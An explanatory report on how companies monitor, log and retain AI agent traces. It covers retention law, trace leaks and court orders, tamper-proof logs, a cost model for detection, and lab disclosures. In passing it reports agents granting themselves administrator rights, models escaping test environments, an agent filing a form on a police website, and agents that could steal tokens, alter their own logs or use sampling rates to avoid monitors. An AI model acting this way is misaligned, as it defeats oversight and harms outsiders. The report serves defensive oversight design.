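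These articles cover only high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess whether a person can repay a loan. An agent that fixes software bugs normally isn't high-risk. The duties also don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

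The GDPR's storage limitation principle allows a company to keep data that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" for the data's purpose. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so the company has to choose a period, justify it, and delete the data or make it anonymous when it ends.

The two laws conflict less than it seems. The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, and the AI Act mentions data protection law in particular. The GDPR, in turn, allows a company to process personal data when a legal duty requires it. So a bank can keep the logs that the AI Act demands for six months, but it can't use that duty to justify keeping everything its agents read.

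The AI Act requires a log of events rather than a full trace. It specifies the log's minimum content only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result. A bank's log for a loan agent might record the time, the model version, the data used in the decision and the employee who approved it. The log doesn't need to include irrelevant material the agent came across, such as the applicant's holiday photos.

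The bank still has these duties under zero data retention. Its AI provider keeps nothing, so the bank has to record the required events itself. If the bank relied on Anthropic's standard copy instead, its records would fall about five months short of the required period.

The GDPR allows an AI provider to keep a copy of personal data for 30 days if there is a legal basis, a suitable contract and adequate security. It doesn't cover a chip design that mentions nobody, because it protects only personal data. Some companies still see the GDPR as a reason to refuse any retention by an AI provider, and Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and GDPR requirements is too sweeping. A company may have other reasons to refuse, such as avoiding the work of meeting the GDPR's conditions or having promised its clients more than the law requires.

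### Different periods for different records

A company can keep different types of records for different periods. For example, it could keep the text of ordinary sessions for 30 days, flagged sessions until someone has finished investigating them, and basic event data for a year. It could keep records of internal tests longer because they contain little personal data.

Keeping the full text of sessions for longer increases the amount of text that an intruder could steal or a court could demand. At 10,000 sessions a week, a 30-day store holds the text of about 43,000 sessions, and a six-month store holds about 260,000. Event data without the text exposes much less.

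Even records without the text of a session can help when a problem is discovered late. Suppose Anthropic had deleted the text of the Philadelphia session after 30 days but kept the time, the tool and the address of each website for a year. On September 28, it could still have found that its model had submitted a form to a police website at 11:27 p.m. on July 18, and searched for every other form that the same process had sent. It could then have asked the websites' operators what the model wrote in those forms, since its own records would no longer show that.

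## What new risks do stored records create?

Someone can steal or alter stored agent traces, and a court can order their owner to keep them or hand them over. The traces attract thieves because they bring together passwords, source code and personal data that a company otherwise keeps in separate systems. Some protections also slow down the people and programs that search the traces for harm.

### How a password gets into the logs

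Suppose a coding agent has to find out why a program can't connect to its database.

1. The agent prints the program's settings file, which contains the database password. Only two engineers and the program itself can normally open this file.
2. The tool's output becomes part of the conversation, so the model's provider receives the password with the next request.
3. The agent program writes the output to the trace, as Microsoft advises for reconstructing incidents.
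4. The company's log collector forwards the trace to an outside analytics service, which draws charts of errors and costs.
5. The analytics service makes a backup.

The password was in one protected file and is now in four other places. If the company logs complete requests, every later request in the session adds another copy.

The 30-day store in the earlier example holds 43,000 sessions. If one in 1,000 of them prints a working password or access key, a thief who copies the store gets 43 of these, along with source code and customers' data. The text takes up about 52 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in seven minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, so a company that notices after 15 minutes would be too late to stop the theft.

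An AI agent could also steal access tokens from stored logs. OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, and an agent looking for a way around a restriction could similarly find tokens in a log store it had access to.

### Two leaks

In January 2025, the security company Wiz examined the internet addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Within minutes it found a database that anyone could search from a browser without a password. One table contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, access keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. An attacker could have taken full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might have been able to read passwords and files on the server. Wiz didn't try this. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

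A single request can produce several log entries, so a million entries do not represent a million conversations. Wiz didn't estimate how many people were affected. The entries dated from January 6, and Wiz published its findings on January 29, according to Fortune (2025). A 30-day deletion rule would therefore not have removed any of them.

The second leak involved only metadata. In November 2025, an attacker exported data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI hired to analyze how developers used its website. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that the attack began with a fraudulent text message. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, but no chats, passwords or access keys. The leak affected some developers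 and a limited number of ChatGPT users, but OpenAI didn't give a total.

OpenAI warned that criminals could use the stolen data to write believable fraudulent messages. For example, they could write to a developer by name and ask for their access key, which the stolen data did not include.

OpenAI received the stolen dataset from Mixpanel on November 25, more than two weeks after Mixpanel discovered the attack, and announced the leak the next day. It then stopped using Mixpanel. Better security on OpenAI's servers would not have prevented this leak, because the attacker never entered them. Sending Mixpanel random codes instead of names and email addresses would have made the data much less useful to a thief.

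Neither leak involved agent traces. A leaked store of full traces could expose both kinds of data at once, with names and email addresses next to the text of the sessions.

### Ordered to keep what users delete

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. The newspaper and other publishers with similar lawsuits wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI was deleting some of these logs, either at users' request or because its own rules required it.

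On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). She noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would keep data marked for deletion if there were no order, and that the number of deleted conversations appeared significant. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the order covered temporary chats and the outputs for paying API customers that OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

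OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that an order to preserve user data disregarded its users' privacy decisions. District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyrights.

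A company's promise to delete data doesn't bind a court. If a judge orders the company to keep the data, it has to obey or risk penalties, even if its users have nothing to do with the lawsuit. US law also requires a company to keep relevant evidence once someone has sued it, even without a court order. In their motion for sanctions, the publishers suing OpenAI argue that it should have suspended its routine deletion when the New York Times sued, more than 16 months before a judge ordered it to keep the data (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

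OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, under the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still has to keep the data it had already set aside. It also has to keep data from accounts the Times has flagged, according to *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025). For most users, then, OpenAI could again permanently delete a chat in October, but had to keep a copy of one the user had deleted in August.

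The order required OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted. A short retention period therefore protects users only until someone sues, but a company can't keep or hand over text it never recorded.

### Ordered to hand over the logs

The publishers also wanted to read the logs. They first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. They later asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million (Lee, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). These were a random sample of conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded those of business and API customers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). The sample period ended months before the preservation order, so the logs OpenAI already had were enough to expose its users' conversations.

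In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' works. Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. OpenAI replied that it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

Judge Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. Judge Wang had found that even conversations without the publishers' articles were relevant, because they could help show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with those articles. Judge Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy. He considered that three safeguards protected it sufficiently, namely the limited sample size, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting how the parties may use the evidence.

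He also distinguished ChatGPT's users from people whose phone calls had been wiretapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. This argument fits agent traces less well. Mr. Keller mentioned his chemotherapy in an email, and Dana's agent fetched the email without asking him, so he had not submitted anything to an AI company himself.

Even a sample that is a small fraction of the store can include many people. If the store held 20 billion conversations and one in 1,000 entered the sample, someone with 1,000 conversations would have a 63 percent chance of having at least one included.

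The latest order to produce more logs appears to be from March 9, 2026. In it, Judge Wang told OpenAI to remove identifying details from two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, and hand them over (the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these conversations date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected texts.

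In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting billions of conversations, some of them after the preservation order. OpenAI denied violating the order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The court did not seem to have ruled on the request by early December. The main question, whether OpenAI's use of the articles was lawful, was also undecided at the start of November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

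Employers can face similar demands. If Dana's colleague sued over the disciplinary hearing in her calendar, his lawyer could ask for every agent trace that mentions him. Police and prosecutors can also demand records, sometimes under an order that forbids the company from telling the person concerned. If a business customer holds its own records, as in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the AI company has little to hand over, and the authorities have to go to the customer.

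### Can anyone rely on the record?

A log is weak evidence if the agent it describes could have altered it. If such a log shows no deletion, an investigator can't tell whether the agent deleted nothing or the log is incomplete. When OpenAI's agents gave themselves administrator rights over the company's package service in June, any log that the service's administrators could edit became doubtful.

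Companies can avoid this by sending each entry immediately to a separate, append-only store. The agent's account can send entries to the store but has no other access to it, and nobody can change or remove an entry before its retention period ends.

A company can also make later changes visible. For each entry, the software calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the entry and on the previous hash:

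h_n = H(h_{n−1}, entry_n)

If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. If the company gives its latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, even the company can't secretly rewrite entries made before the last handover. The hashes don't show whether an entry was true or whether someone failed to record an event, so investigators need an independent source such as network logs.

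An incomplete record can cause a dispute even if nobody meant to falsify it. The News Plaintiffs claim that OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. In their view, this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. A protected log of each deletion, with its time and reason, would have made this claim easier to check.

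Append-only storage seems to conflict with a duty to delete personal data. One solution is to encrypt each session with its own key, store the keys elsewhere, and destroy each key when the session's retention period ends. The text then becomes unreadable, but the hashes still match.

### Protecting the store without losing the evidence

The table shows how the main protections affect detection.

| Protection | Main benefit | Effect on detection |
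|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys that expire quickly | Stolen ones soon stop working | None |
| Storing less content | Less to steal or hand over | Weaker if it removes evidence |
| Shorter retention | Fewer sessions in the store | Weaker for slow attacks and harm discovered late |
| Encryption with separately held keys | A copy of the store is useless by itself | Slower, especially for large searches |
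| Logged access by reviewers | Discourages snooping by staff | Almost none |
| Separate, append-only storage | The agent can't alter its record | Stronger evidence |

Passwords and keys that expire quickly greatly reduce the risk from stolen records without weakening detection. If each of the 43 working credentials in the store expired an hour after the agent printed it, a thief would find an average of only 0.06 that still worked, or about one for every 17 thefts. However, changing older systems to use such credentials can take a lot of work.

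Storing less content can go wrong if software removes too much. OpenAI used an AI tool to redact the 20 million conversations before handing them over in December 2025. The tool made more than 19 billion redactions, which Judge Wang put at over a thousand per conversation. She called the result "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. It could do this because it still had the original text, which a company would not have if it ran such a tool on its traces before storing them.

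Encryption helps only if the thief can't also get the key. Many companies encrypt their disks, which protects the data if someone steals a disk. But a database on an encrypted disk still returns readable text to anyone who has access to it, so disk encryption alone would not have protected DeepSeek's logs.

If the keys are held separately, the store contains only unreadable text, and the monitor has to request a key from another system for each session it examines. That system can limit the number of requests. A monitor that reads 10,000 sessions a week needs about 60 keys an hour. With a limit of 600 an hour, a thief who had taken over the monitor's account would need three days to read all 43,000 sessions, instead of the seven minutes it took to copy them. The company would have time to notice the unusual number of requests and block the account.

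The same limit would slow down the company's own investigators, who would also need three days to search the whole store unless someone with the authority raised it. At 600 an hour, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts would have taken more than 90 years.

Requiring a second person to approve each decryption can delay the response to an alert, and a harmful agent may keep working during the delay. A company can avoid most of this harm by letting reviewers pause an agent before they get approval to read its trace.

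## How much monitoring is worth its cost?

A company should keep adding monitoring as long as the harm each addition avoids outweighs its cost and any harm it causes. Companies publish too little data to calculate this for real agents, but a small model with invented numbers can be used to see which kinds of spending help most. Cutting detection time from a day to half an hour can save a great deal of money, but cutting it further to a few minutes usually saves little.

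### What faster detection saves

Suppose a company's agents cause N incidents a year. Each does a fixed harm F at once and further harm h for every hour until someone contains it. With detection time D and response time R, the company loses:

yearly loss = N(F + h(D + R))

Let N be 4, F $200,000, h $10,000 and R one hour. All of these figures are invented.

| Detection time | Harm per incident | Yearly loss |
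|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | $450,000 | $1,800,000 |
| 30 minutes | $215,000 | $860,000 |
| 6 minutes | $211,000 | $844,000 |
| None | $210,000 | $840,000 |

Each hour cut from D saves N × h, or $40,000 a year. Going from 24 hours to 30 minutes saves $940,000, and going from 30 minutes to 6 saves only $16,000. Faster detection cannot bring the annual loss below $840,000, because $800,000 of it happens immediately and the other $40,000 builds up during the response.

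If D is half an hour, a preventive control that halves the number of incidents would save $430,000 a year, 27 times as much as the faster alert. The savings from prevention and faster detection overlap. If D is still 24 hours, halving the incidents saves $900,000 a year and faster detection saves $940,000, but doing both saves $1.37 million instead of $1.84 million, because faster detection then applies to only two incidents a year.

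In the model, harm grows steadily until someone stops it. If the damage is complete before D + R has passed, a slightly faster alert prevents none of it. The hourly harm can also be hard to estimate, even afterwards. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. The harm depends on who looked at the data during that time.

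The model also assumes that the monitor catches every incident. Suppose it catches 90 percent of them within half an hour, and the company learns of the rest after ten days. The average D is then about 24.5 hours and the yearly loss is $1.82 million, slightly more than if the monitor had caught everything after a full day. Catching 95 percent would save $479,000 a year, while cutting the delay for the incidents it already catches to six minutes would save $14,400 a year. A company in this position should look for the sessions its monitor misses before paying for a faster monitor.

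### Where the next addition stops paying

Monitoring has to save more than it costs in computing, review and storage. Suppose the company spends $1.2 million a year on running its agents. If the rate in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* applied here, the computing for monitoring would cost $240,000. A reviewer might cost $150,000, and storing and protecting the traces $50,000. The total of $440,000 is less than half of the $940,000 that the company saves by reducing D from a day to half an hour. Reducing D further, to six minutes, would save another $16,000, which is less than a second reviewer would cost for six weeks.

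Introducing monitoring can also interrupt other work, and computing bills don't include the cost of the delay. For two weeks in the summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, partly to extend its monitoring and partly to strengthen its research environments.

For a monitor that runs at regular intervals, it is possible to calculate the best interval. If it reads the same amount of text at each check, its cost is proportional to the number of checks. Let c be the yearly cost of checking once an hour. An interval of t hours delays detection by t/2 on average, so the combined cost of delay and checking is:

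N × h × t/2 + c/t

This is lowest when t = √(2c/(N × h)). If c is $20,000, the best interval is one hour and the combined cost is $40,000 a year. Checking every half hour would raise it to $50,000, and checking every six minutes to $202,000. Because of the square root, a company whose incidents do four times as much harm per hour should check only twice as often. (A monitor that reads only new text costs little more when it runs more often, so the best interval is shorter.)

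The value of recording another kind of data depends on how many additional incidents it reveals. In the example with the ten-day delay, each additional percentage point of incidents caught saves about $96,000 a year. Suppose a monitor catches 70 percent of incidents from tool calls alone, 90 percent with the full text added, and 91 percent with stored activations as well. At the storage prices assumed earlier, the text saves $1.9 million a year and costs about $150 a year to store, plus the cost of having a monitor read it. The activations save another $96,000 but cost about $744,000 to store, so the company should either leave them out or score them while the model is running and then discard them.

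Detection is worth more than this if the company learns from it. Each repair that prevents a similar incident saves a further $215,000, even if the company found the first incident months late. This is a reason to catch more incidents and keep good records, but not to pay for faster alerts.

### Costs that fall on other people

The calculation so far leaves out the loss of privacy, because the company doesn't pay the people who lose it. Suppose a store of traces contains data about 50,000 people, a thief has a 1 percent chance of copying it in any year, and a theft would do an average of $100 of harm to each person. The expected harm is $50,000 a year. If the company expects to pay only $10 per person for letters and legal advice after a theft, it will budget $5,000 a year.

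Even the $100 is a guess. It may be too high for someone whose address leaks and far too low for Mr. Keller, whose emails mention his chemotherapy. No market exists where he could name a price, and he had no say in whether the company recorded his emails. Reading disturbing material is also hard on reviewers, and their salaries may not make up for it.

A company that ignores these costs will record too much. If it also ignores the harm its agents do to outsiders, such as Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police, it will monitor too little. These two errors don't cancel out, since they affect different people. A company could easily store its customers' emails to protect itself from lawsuits and never check whether its agents send false reports to strangers.

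In the example above, storing the full text avoids $1.9 million of harm a year, or $38 for each of the 50,000 people whose data is stored. The company can ask whether those people would accept that much intrusion for $38 a year, which is easier to discuss than what privacy is worth in general. If an item of data, such as the appointments in Dana's calendar, reveals no additional incidents, any loss of privacy is a reason to leave it out. For the most sensitive data, it makes more sense to set limits first, including those the law requires, and then look for the best monitoring within them.

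### Matching monitoring to risk

Srikumar and Nguyen propose that companies monitor each agent according to the risk of what it does. An agent that summarizes meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on a loan application. They argue that companies currently decide how much to monitor based on their engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. They also advise against logging every reasoning step and tool call. They write that network security made a similar change when companies began to record samples of their traffic, such as one data packet in 1,000.

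*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a related plan at Google DeepMind. The plan uses one scale for how well a model could evade detection and another for how much harm it could do. For low-risk, reversible actions, reviewing transcripts after a delay is enough. Google would have to block particularly dangerous actions, such as major cyberattacks, before they happen. A more capable model would therefore need stronger controls even if its job stayed the same.

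Srikumar and Nguyen argue that monitoring is for the failures a company can't predict. Some people object that companies should instead limit what agents can do, for example with sandboxes. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits matter, but say that relying on them alone assumes a company can predict how its agents will fail.

This is a good reason to have both, but it also causes a problem for their own proposal, because a company has to predict which agents are dangerous before it can decide which ones to monitor closely. Anthropic examined only 0.2 percent of the traffic in which its most serious incidents happened.

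Companies can reduce this problem by sorting agents by what they can access instead of what they are supposed to do. A meeting-notes agent that can also send email belongs in a higher group than its job suggests. Companies should also examine a few percent of sessions in the lowest group, chosen at random, so that repeated harm there eventually shows up, and they need to re-sort an agent whenever it gains a new tool. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026.

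### Three deployments

The next table applies the loss model to three agents, again with invented figures and a response time of one hour. The coding agent has the same figures as in the first example. The patient-records agent causes an incident only once every two years, but most of the harm happens immediately.

| Agent | N | F | h | Saved by cutting D from 24 hours to 30 minutes | Saved by then halving N |
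|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads public web pages | 4 | $1,000 | $100 | $9,400 | $2,300 |
| Writes code, with access to live systems | 4 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $940,000 | $430,000 |
| Handles patients' records | 0.5 | $2,000,000 | $10,000 | $117,500 | $503,750 |

A night reviewer isn't worth the cost for the public-page agent. For the coding agent, fast detection and prevention are both worth their cost. For the patient-records agent, prevention is worth over four times as much as faster detection. A reasonable plan for each agent might look like this.

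| | Public pages | Coding with live access | Patients' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prevent** | Logins, forms, uploads, access to internal files | Access beyond one project, immediate deletion, permission changes without approval | Access to patients outside the task, sending records to unapproved addresses |
| **Record** | Web addresses, times, amount of data sent | Tool calls, full text, chain of thought if available, network logs | Which record the agent opened or changed, when, and for which employee; text only after a flag |
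| **Keep** | One year | Text for 30 days, event data for one year, flagged sessions until the investigation ends | Flagged text until the investigation ends, access log for at least a year or longer if health law requires it |
| **Alert** | The team that runs the agent, during working hours | The user first, then an engineer on call at any hour who may stop the agent | The hospital's own security and privacy staff, at any hour |

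**The agent that reads public pages** can still do harm, as agents limited to page requests did on DseWiki. The company can limit the agent to a list of approved sites or cap its requests to any one site. The web addresses it requests are worth keeping for a year because the victims are outside the company and may complain late, as the Philadelphia police could have done. The log needs some protection, since a web address can contain a user's search terms.

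**The coding agent** needs the most complete record, because harmful commands often look like ordinary work. Its access tokens should expire quickly, so that the record contains few that still work. After its models' break-ins, Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape from a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A company could use a similar check for the few commands that delete live data.

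Ending the task because of a false alarm wastes a lot of time. The monitor OpenAI added for its long-task model can instead pause the session and ask the user to review it, and the user can let the work continue if nothing is wrong. This takes a few minutes if the user is at their desk, but if they are asleep, an alert about a serious action has to go to someone else.

The monitor also needs a description of what the task allows. Anthropic asks outside testers of its models to give the monitor the scope of each exercise. It also advises them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access, which may be wrong.

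Such a monitor will probably find mostly mistakes. Google's prototype reviewed a million tasks by coding agents, and Shah and Flynn report that most of the flagged events came from agents that misunderstood their instructions or were too eager to finish the job. Google used the results to build a live monitor that checks its Gemini Spark agent for problems such as accidental deletion. Narrow permissions protect against both such mistakes and deliberate sabotage.

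**The agent that handles patients' records** should have access only to the record of the patient it is working on. If it then goes wrong, it can leak one record instead of 100,000, which reduces F as well as N. A blocking check on every message that leaves the hospital adds little delay, because the agent sends few messages. Blocking the agent from reading a record is riskier, since a false alarm could delay treatment. A doctor should be able to override the block, and the log should show who did so and why.

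The log and the alert only have to include each record's number, not the diagnosis. Reviewers can then often see that an agent opened 300 records in an hour, and they learn nothing about the patients' health. They would need the text of the record to find out whether the agent had changed a dose incorrectly, so a pharmacist or doctor should approve dose changes before the agent makes them.

### Barriers that practitioners report

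Companies that want to follow such a plan face several practical barriers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected them for NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the agency published in March as AI 800-4. The study covers all kinds of deployed AI systems, with particular attention to advanced generative models.

They held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two were for 33 experts from federal agencies and 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the third was for 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. These numbers add up to 216, although the study gives a total of more than 250. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes.

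Rao and colleagues define a barrier as a known obstacle to rigorous monitoring. These are the ones that most affect its cost:

- **Money and computing.** Participants named the cost of comprehensive monitoring, especially for agents with long tasks. One said that either monitoring must become cheap enough to be practical or companies must be willing to pay more.
- **Staff.** Companies struggle to hire qualified experts and train existing employees. Without them, a company may choose the wrong things to monitor and feel too confident about the result.
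- **Human review.** People can't easily keep up as a company gives a system to more users.
- **Privacy and security.** Logs can expose users even without their names, because times and details of activity may be enough to identify them.
- **Incentives.** Competition rewards speed, and customers may not want to pay for monitoring as an extra feature. One participant complained that AI makers and deployers have too few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people.
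- **Scattered logs.** When a system runs on many machines, it is hard to bring its logs together.

The last two barriers help explain why a company may monitor less than is optimal under the loss model. If it doesn't pay for the harm, its own F and h are lower than the true values. If its logs are scattered, it has to pay to connect them before it can detect anything that involves several systems.

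The study shows what practitioners find difficult, but not how many companies have each problem or what it costs them. It included only papers from before July 2025, so its evidence predates the 2026 incidents. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, highlights whether monitoring should depend on risk as an open question. Many practitioners might therefore accept Srikumar and Nguyen's proposal as advice, but it isn't an established standard.

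### What companies should report

To apply the loss model to a real company, an outsider would need to know how much of its agents' activity the company examines, how much harm it catches and how quickly. GovAI asks for such figures in four of its five recommendations to companies that monitor their own internal agents. The fifth is to make the invented attacks in their tests resemble real ones. The table shows what the two companies that have disclosed the most seem to have published by early December 2026.

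| GovAI's recommendation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored in each type of deployment | Yes, for February to July; no percentages since it widened its monitoring in August | Says it monitors all training runs, evaluations and environments with tools for its most advanced models |
| Report the share of invented attacks that reach human review | Only how often its monitors flag them | No |
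| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | No | No |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Only for individual incidents | Only for individual incidents and a replay |
| Make invented attacks resemble real ones | Uses outside testers, but gives no measure of realism | Replays real cases, which its monitors may already have been built to catch |

Anthropic's coverage figures are the most detailed. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the text from Anthropic's agent programs reached the monitor that reads both the prompt and the answer. Anthropic examined 5 percent of another group of outputs with reasoning and tool use. It examined only 0.02 percent of its remaining traffic, and did so inconsistently. In August, it extended monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use, which could mean 60 percent or 99 percent.

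A company can calculate the share of all attacks it catches by multiplying the first three figures. Suppose it examines half of its agents' activity, 80 percent of the attacks in that half reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 90 percent of those. It then catches 36 percent of all attacks.

Neither company has published enough to do this calculation. In April, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to make clear that its testers had attacked only one key part of the monitoring system. In February and March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In July, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which its model for long tasks had misbehaved. It reported that its new safeguards caught "considerably more" harmful actions and missed only minor ones, but gave no rates.

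A company's detection times can mislead if it reports only the incidents that its monitors found. On July 23, Anthropic began the search that revealed three break-ins by its models, about three months after the earliest one. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar pointed out that the search began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. A useful report would therefore state who or what discovered each incident and how long discovery took.

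Google could become the third company to report such figures. Shah and Flynn say Google tracks coverage, recall and time-to-response, but they don't give any values.

Publishing these figures also has risks. Anthropic left some weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version of its August report so that they wouldn't end up in search results or in the training data of future models. An agent or a dishonest employee could use detailed sampling rates to work out where nobody is likely to look. The share of test attacks that reach a reviewer and the usual delay would be much less useful for avoiding detection. Companies could publish those two figures and give the detailed sampling rates to an outside auditor.
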